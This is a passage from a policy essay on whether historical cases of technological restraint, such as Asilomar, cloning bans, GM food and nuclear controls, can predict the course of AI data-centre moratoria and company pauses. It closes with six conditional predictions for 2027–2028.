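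The data-centre disputes show how much the level of government matters. *As data center worries grow, here is every US state* (Collins, 2026) reported in June 2026 that state bills were struggling to pass while towns and councils were winning. The next month New York became the first state to impose a moratorium, which lasts up to a year and covers data centres that draw at least 50 megawatts (Jackson and Bernard, 2026, *How to Use Your Community’s Data Center Moratorium*). By August at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction, but governors and state lawmakers hesitated to follow New York (Aton, 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). Texas has since paused permits too. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) describes restrictions that officials adopted before anyone had proposed a project.

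These halts haven't slowed construction much. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports a project-by-project check by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Of the roughly 21 gigawatts of data centres planned in areas with moratoria, only about 2.3 gigawatts, or 11%, were likely to face delays. The other projects avoided delay because the moratorium didn't cover their site or permit, or because its timing didn't affect them. Companies expect to open 38 gigawatts of data centres in 2027.

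This count leaves out the Texas pause. It also measures likely delays, whereas Goldman Sachs's much higher figure of 45% is the share of planned growth that it warned moratoria could affect. Even so, the count suggests that excluded publics can often get a local halt, but that these halts rarely have much effect on the technology.

### Why some voluntary halts hold

A voluntary halt seems likely to last while there are few rivals and little at stake. The 1974 pause fits this pattern, because the field was small and had few commercial interests. He Jiankui, seeking fame and perhaps a business, broke a norm that any well-equipped fertility clinic could have broken.

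AI fits this pattern less well. Only a handful of companies can train the most capable models, yet none of them joined the 2023 pause, and Anthropic later dropped its promise to stop if its safety measures fell behind. Having few rivals doesn't seem to encourage restraint much when each has a great deal to lose. But OpenAI cancelled a valuable release in 2026 and Anthropic delayed a training run, so high stakes don't rule out restraint.

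The length of a halt may better explain whether it holds. The biologists knew that a conference would reconsider their pause within months, and Anthropic's delay was to last at least six weeks. The norm against edited babies had no end date, and someone broke it within three years. A company can plan around a short delay, but it can't easily ask investors to accept one that may never end.

### Punishment at home, no rule abroad

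After He Jiankui's experiment, China imprisoned him and rewrote its laws, while the World Health Organization produced only recommendations. After the Hugging Face break-in, California sued OpenAI, but no international rule followed. The closest thing to one is a hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents. The White House announced steps towards the hotline in September 2026, and Amodei welcomed them.

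Two episodes are very little evidence, and a breach may not be the deciding factor. Governments also failed to agree on a binding treaty against cloning, and in that case no one had cloned a child. A simpler explanation is that governments can immediately punish people in their own territory, whereas a treaty needs the consent of countries with different values and interests.

Nuclear technology is a good counterexample. Exporting countries responded to India's 1974 test of a nuclear device by setting up the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which Vermeer lists among efforts to restrict the transfer of nuclear material. A few exporters controlled something that others needed. The same is partly true of advanced computer chips, so an international rule on AI is more plausible than the biological cases suggest.

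### Do benefits make opposition fade?

People largely accepted IVF, which gave couples children, and recombinant DNA, which gave patients insulin. Europeans kept rejecting GM food that offered shoppers no benefit, and few people have ever wanted cloning.

Polls found majority support for IVF within days of the first IVF birth, so it isn't clear that much opposition faded. American shoppers gained as little from GM soybeans as European shoppers did, yet US farmers planted them across the country. AI is the hardest case to explain because most Americans have used it recently, yet far more expect it to harm the country than to help it.

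Benefits seem to protect a technology by creating people who will fight a ban, more than by changing minds. Alabama's legislators protected IVF clinics in 2024 although many of them opposed abortion. American farmers had a stake in GM crops that European shoppers lacked. AI has more than a billion users who could fight a ban, but they have not yet lost anything to a halt.

### Where AI differs

IVF, cloning and heritable editing all became controversial before anyone could buy them, whereas AI was already in mass use when opposition to it peaked. GM food was also on sale in Europe before most people objected, but that didn't prevent its rejection, because shoppers could switch to another product without losing anything. Many people would lose more by giving up AI, especially at work.

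AI also involves far more money than germline editing. The largest known investment in edited babies is $30 million. The data centres due to open in 2027 will be able to draw about as much power as 38 large nuclear reactors produce.

Rivalry between states also matters more for AI. No government thought it would lose a war by falling behind on IVF, whereas Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Governments may overestimate how long they can stay ahead. Vermeer notes that a 1946 American law tried to keep atomic knowledge inside the country, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb three years later.

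Many AI developers warn about their own products. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Import AI, 2025) that the industry was growing "extremely powerful systems that we do not fully understand". Biologists also warned about their own work in 1974, but they stopped their experiments while they looked for an answer. The makers of GM seeds, by contrast, insisted that their products were safe. An AI company will find it harder to call its critics ignorant when its own executives share some of their fears.

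AI also affects people's jobs and electricity bills, whereas embryo editing will never happen to most people, who would object to it only on moral grounds. This gives AI a much larger pool of potential opponents. But governments can settle complaints about jobs and bills more easily, by making data centres pay more for power or by compensating people, while compensation can't resolve an objection based on the belief that an embryo is a person.

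Finally, officials can count data centres and advanced chips. AI Impacts' 2023 essay *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* points out that at several stages of the supply chain, only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work. It also admits that the main weakness of hardware controls is that better algorithms could make powerful AI possible with less hardware.

### The RAND comparison, two years on

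Vermeer's RAND report compares four earlier technologies on characteristics that affect how easily governments can control them. It has no column for AI, so the last column below is an assessment as of December 2026.

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering | AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Both military and civilian uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
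| High barriers to competing | Yes | Decreasing over time | No | No | Yes, for the most capable models |
| Physical assets that governments can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes for training, no for a copied model |

The "No" for military uses of genetic engineering describes policy at the time of Asilomar. Vermeer warns that the threat has changed since.

In 2024 Vermeer described three possible futures for AI without saying which was most likely. If AI was dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on hardware that governments could monitor, the nuclear model might suit it. If it posed little risk, governments could leave it largely to the private sector, as they had with the internet. If it was dangerous but cheap to build, shared norms like those in genetics might work better than strict controls.

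The Hugging Face break-in makes the low-risk future hard to believe for the most capable models. These models now look most like nuclear technology, but only while they are new. Training one takes a huge data centre, but the finished model is a file, and anyone who obtains a copy needs much less hardware to run it.

Vermeer's account of encryption suggests that trying to control such files could fail and do harm. Until the late 1990s, the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. The people security agencies worried about most could still get it, while American software companies lost sales. Some products used deliberately weakened encryption to comply, and in 2023 researchers were still finding security holes linked to that practice.

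Nuclear technology is a misleading comparison in one important way. States built the first bombs, and the public saw what the bombs did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Vermeer doubted that AI would ever inspire the same fear. The break-in did little visible damage and has not inspired that fear.

Vermeer also thought that a moratorium on AI was unlikely to succeed unless people agreed on the risks, but that a shocking incident might change this. A fairly mild incident has now occurred, and so far it has led to a voluntary accord, a lawsuit and two decisions by companies to hold back. This is more than the 2023 letter achieved, but far less than a moratorium.

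### Technologies that people gave up

A few biological disputes provide limited evidence for predictions, and some researchers have studied a wider range of technologies. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, described many delayed and abandoned technologies in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). Maas has put the full list at about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need investigating.

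People have held back from technologies for very different reasons. English investors neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. A Soviet committee cancelled an early version of the internet. States undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Maas thinks we underestimate how often this happens, because a technology that nobody built leaves few traces and in hindsight looks as if it could never have worked.

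The catalogue is less useful for predicting public resistance than its length suggests, because Maas found that concern about risks, treaties, reputation or public pressure was the real reason for restraint in only a few cases. Restraint can also be partial. According to Maastricht University (2019), Americans turned against cloud seeding after learning that their government had used it in the Vietnam War, and federal funding fell to under $1 million a year by 2000. Small projects to prevent droughts continued.

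Harrison, who studied the European campaign against GM food, also examined six technologies that attracted protests. Harrison wanted to answer DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, who had argued that attempts to contain general-purpose technologies fail in the long run. Harrison estimated how many percentage points the protests added to the probability of each outcome.

| Technology | Outcome | Estimated effect of protests (percentage points) |
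|---|---|---|
| Dimming sunlight with particles in the stratosphere | Harvard's experiment cancelled | 30–60 |
| | British experiment cancelled | 10–30 |
| Nuclear weapons | President Reagan's move towards a freeze | 20–40 |
| | Later arms treaties | 5–15 |
| | Kazakhstan gives up its weapons | 5–15 |
| | Sweden ends its programme | 1–15 |
| Fossil fuels | Tougher British climate targets in 2019 | 40–70 |
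| Nuclear power | Germany closes its reactors | 10–30 |
| CFCs, which damage the ozone layer | National bans in the 1970s | 5–25 |
| | Stricter international rules from 1990 | 1–10 |
| GM food | European halt on approvals | 30–50 |

These figures are guesses, based on a few hours' research for most of the cases. Harrison looked mainly at technologies that somebody did restrain, so we can't use the figures to estimate how often protests fail. The differences between the figures are still interesting, because Harrison gave protests the most credit for changing one government's policy or one university's plans, and very little for international agreements. The data-centre campaigns fit this pattern well, since each one needs to persuade only a single council.

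Maas and Harrison were writing before most of the AI disputes, so their expectations can be checked against what happened. Maas named three conditions that had helped past restraint and seemed absent or weaker for AI:

- **No profits along the way.** Some abandoned technologies needed years of work before anyone could sell anything. AI companies now sell each new model as they go, so this condition is even further from being met than it was in 2022.
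- **A single owner.** One institution could often cancel a project by itself. Several companies in at least two countries now compete to build the most capable AI.
- **Public aversion.** This has changed most. Majorities of Americans now oppose local data centres and want more regulation of AI.

The midterms partly removed Harrison's biggest doubt from 2023, that AI protesters had no allies in power. Harrison had also advised protesters to talk about injustice more than extinction. The largest movement to appear since then is about who pays for electricity and water, which supports that advice, although the movement may have grown for reasons unrelated to messaging.

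### Were those technologies just unprofitable?

The main objection to all these examples is that people gave up only what they didn't much need. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil argue in *The future of AI is already written* (2025) that a technology is easy to restrain when substitutes work almost as well. Countries without nuclear power can burn coal or gas. Nuclear weapons have no substitute, and several states built them despite international pressure. Cloning seems to be an exception, but any advantage from it would take decades to appear. AI would bring large advantages quickly, so they expect efforts to prevent full automation to fail.

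Barnett and his co-authors run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, and their essay ends with a job advertisement. Their commercial interest is a reason to check the argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. The argument also fits the best explanation for why cloning bans have lasted, which is that few people want cloning.

The research group AI Impacts has tried to show that some restrained technologies were very valuable. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that geoengineering to cool the planet could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. It gives a similar total for vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers, which it estimates could have saved 100,000 to a million lives during the COVID-19 pandemic. Its estimate for nuclear power is far smaller, at $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

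These figures show that societies do give up large benefits, but they only partly answer the objection. A company that sprayed the particles could collect very little of the value of a cooler planet, because most of it would go to people everywhere. An AI company can charge its customers, so the incentive to continue is much stronger for AI, even if the total benefit is no larger.

Hindsight is a problem for the objection too. Cloning now looks like something nobody wanted, but around the turn of the century the magazine *Wired* presented it as the coming future, according to *the myth of technological inevitability*. In 1997 Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote in *Wired* that fear of clones was "just another form of racism". If cloning had become common, people would probably now cite it as proof that bans never work.

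Luke Drago, who co-founded an AI start-up, replied to Mechanize that people can choose which technologies to develop first. He may be right even if Barnett and colleagues are too, because they accept that delay and regulation may be possible and deny only that humanity can give up such a technology for good. The claim in AI Impacts' 2023 essay is also limited, since most of the pauses it describes have lasted about 50 years and it offers much less evidence for one of 1,000 years. Even a five-year delay would matter a great deal to anyone predicting the next decade of AI policy.

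### How much a few cases can show

Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that disagreements about whether AI will transform society are often disagreements about how to interpret the history of technology. A small calculation shows why that history can't settle the question.

Suppose a pattern appeared in all five biological technologies discussed here: recombinant DNA, IVF, cloning, GM food and heritable editing. Laplace's rule of succession gives the probability that the next case will fit as (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2), where *s* is the number of past cases that fit and *n* is the total. Here *s* and *n* are both 5, so the probability is 6/7, or about 86%.

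The rule assumes that every underlying frequency from 0% to 100% was equally likely before anyone looked at the cases. On that assumption, there is still a 5% chance that the true frequency is below 61%, and the chance that the next five cases would all fit is 6/11, or about 55%.

Even 86% is too high, because the rule treats the cases as independent and they were not. The same scientists took part in several of them, and Dolly affected the dispute over GM food as well as the one over cloning. If the five cases contained only as much information as two independent ones, the estimate would fall to 75%.

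The cases were also hand-picked. If five of ten disputes fit a pattern, someone who remembers only those five will use Laplace's rule of succession to estimate a 6/7, or 86%, chance that the next one fits, while someone who counts all ten will get 6/12, or 50%. This error is likely because famous disputes are probably the ones that produced a dramatic halt or scandal.

None of the patterns above holds in every case. Experts paused or asked for a pause first in three of the ten rows, which gives 4/12, or 33%, under Laplace's rule of succession. That figure is too precise, because splitting the cases into rows differently would change it.

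### Six predictions

The reasons behind past outcomes, such as who could block something and what they stood to lose, are a safer basis for prediction than how often each outcome occurred. Each prediction below depends on a condition and could be wrong.

1. If household electricity prices keep rising in 2027, at least one more state will pause permits for large data centres by the end of that year. Heatmap News' *These 5 States Are Primed for a Data Center Pause* (2026) picks out New Hampshire, Arizona, Kansas, Ohio and Oklahoma as the likeliest. It would count against this prediction if no state did so while towns and counties kept adopting moratoria.

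2. If governments with temporary halts make data centres pay for the power and water they use, most will then let the halts end, as Cambridge and the European Union did once they had new rules. The prediction will have failed if most of the one-year moratoria from 2026 have become permanent bans by the end of 2028.

3. If no law binds its competitors, no leading AI company will choose to stop training its most capable models for more than six months. One company doing so while it could still afford to train them, and while its rivals carried on, would be enough to refute this.

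4. If AI agents cause serious damage outside the company that runs them, the country or state where it happens will pass binding new rules within 18 months, but the United States and China will not sign a binding treaty limiting AI development in that time. Either a treaty or a failure to pass any new rules would count against this.

5. If restrictions make AI noticeably more expensive or harder to get, regular users and their employers will campaign against them, and support for moratoria will fall most among those users. It would count against this if their support held steady or rose after prices went up.

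6. If people continue to blame AI for lost jobs and higher bills, wider use will not make them much more hopeful about it. In Annenberg's summer 2026 survey, 39% of Americans expected AI to have a negative effect on the country. A fall below 30% by the end of 2028, with those complaints as common as before, would suggest that familiarity matters more than this prediction assumes.
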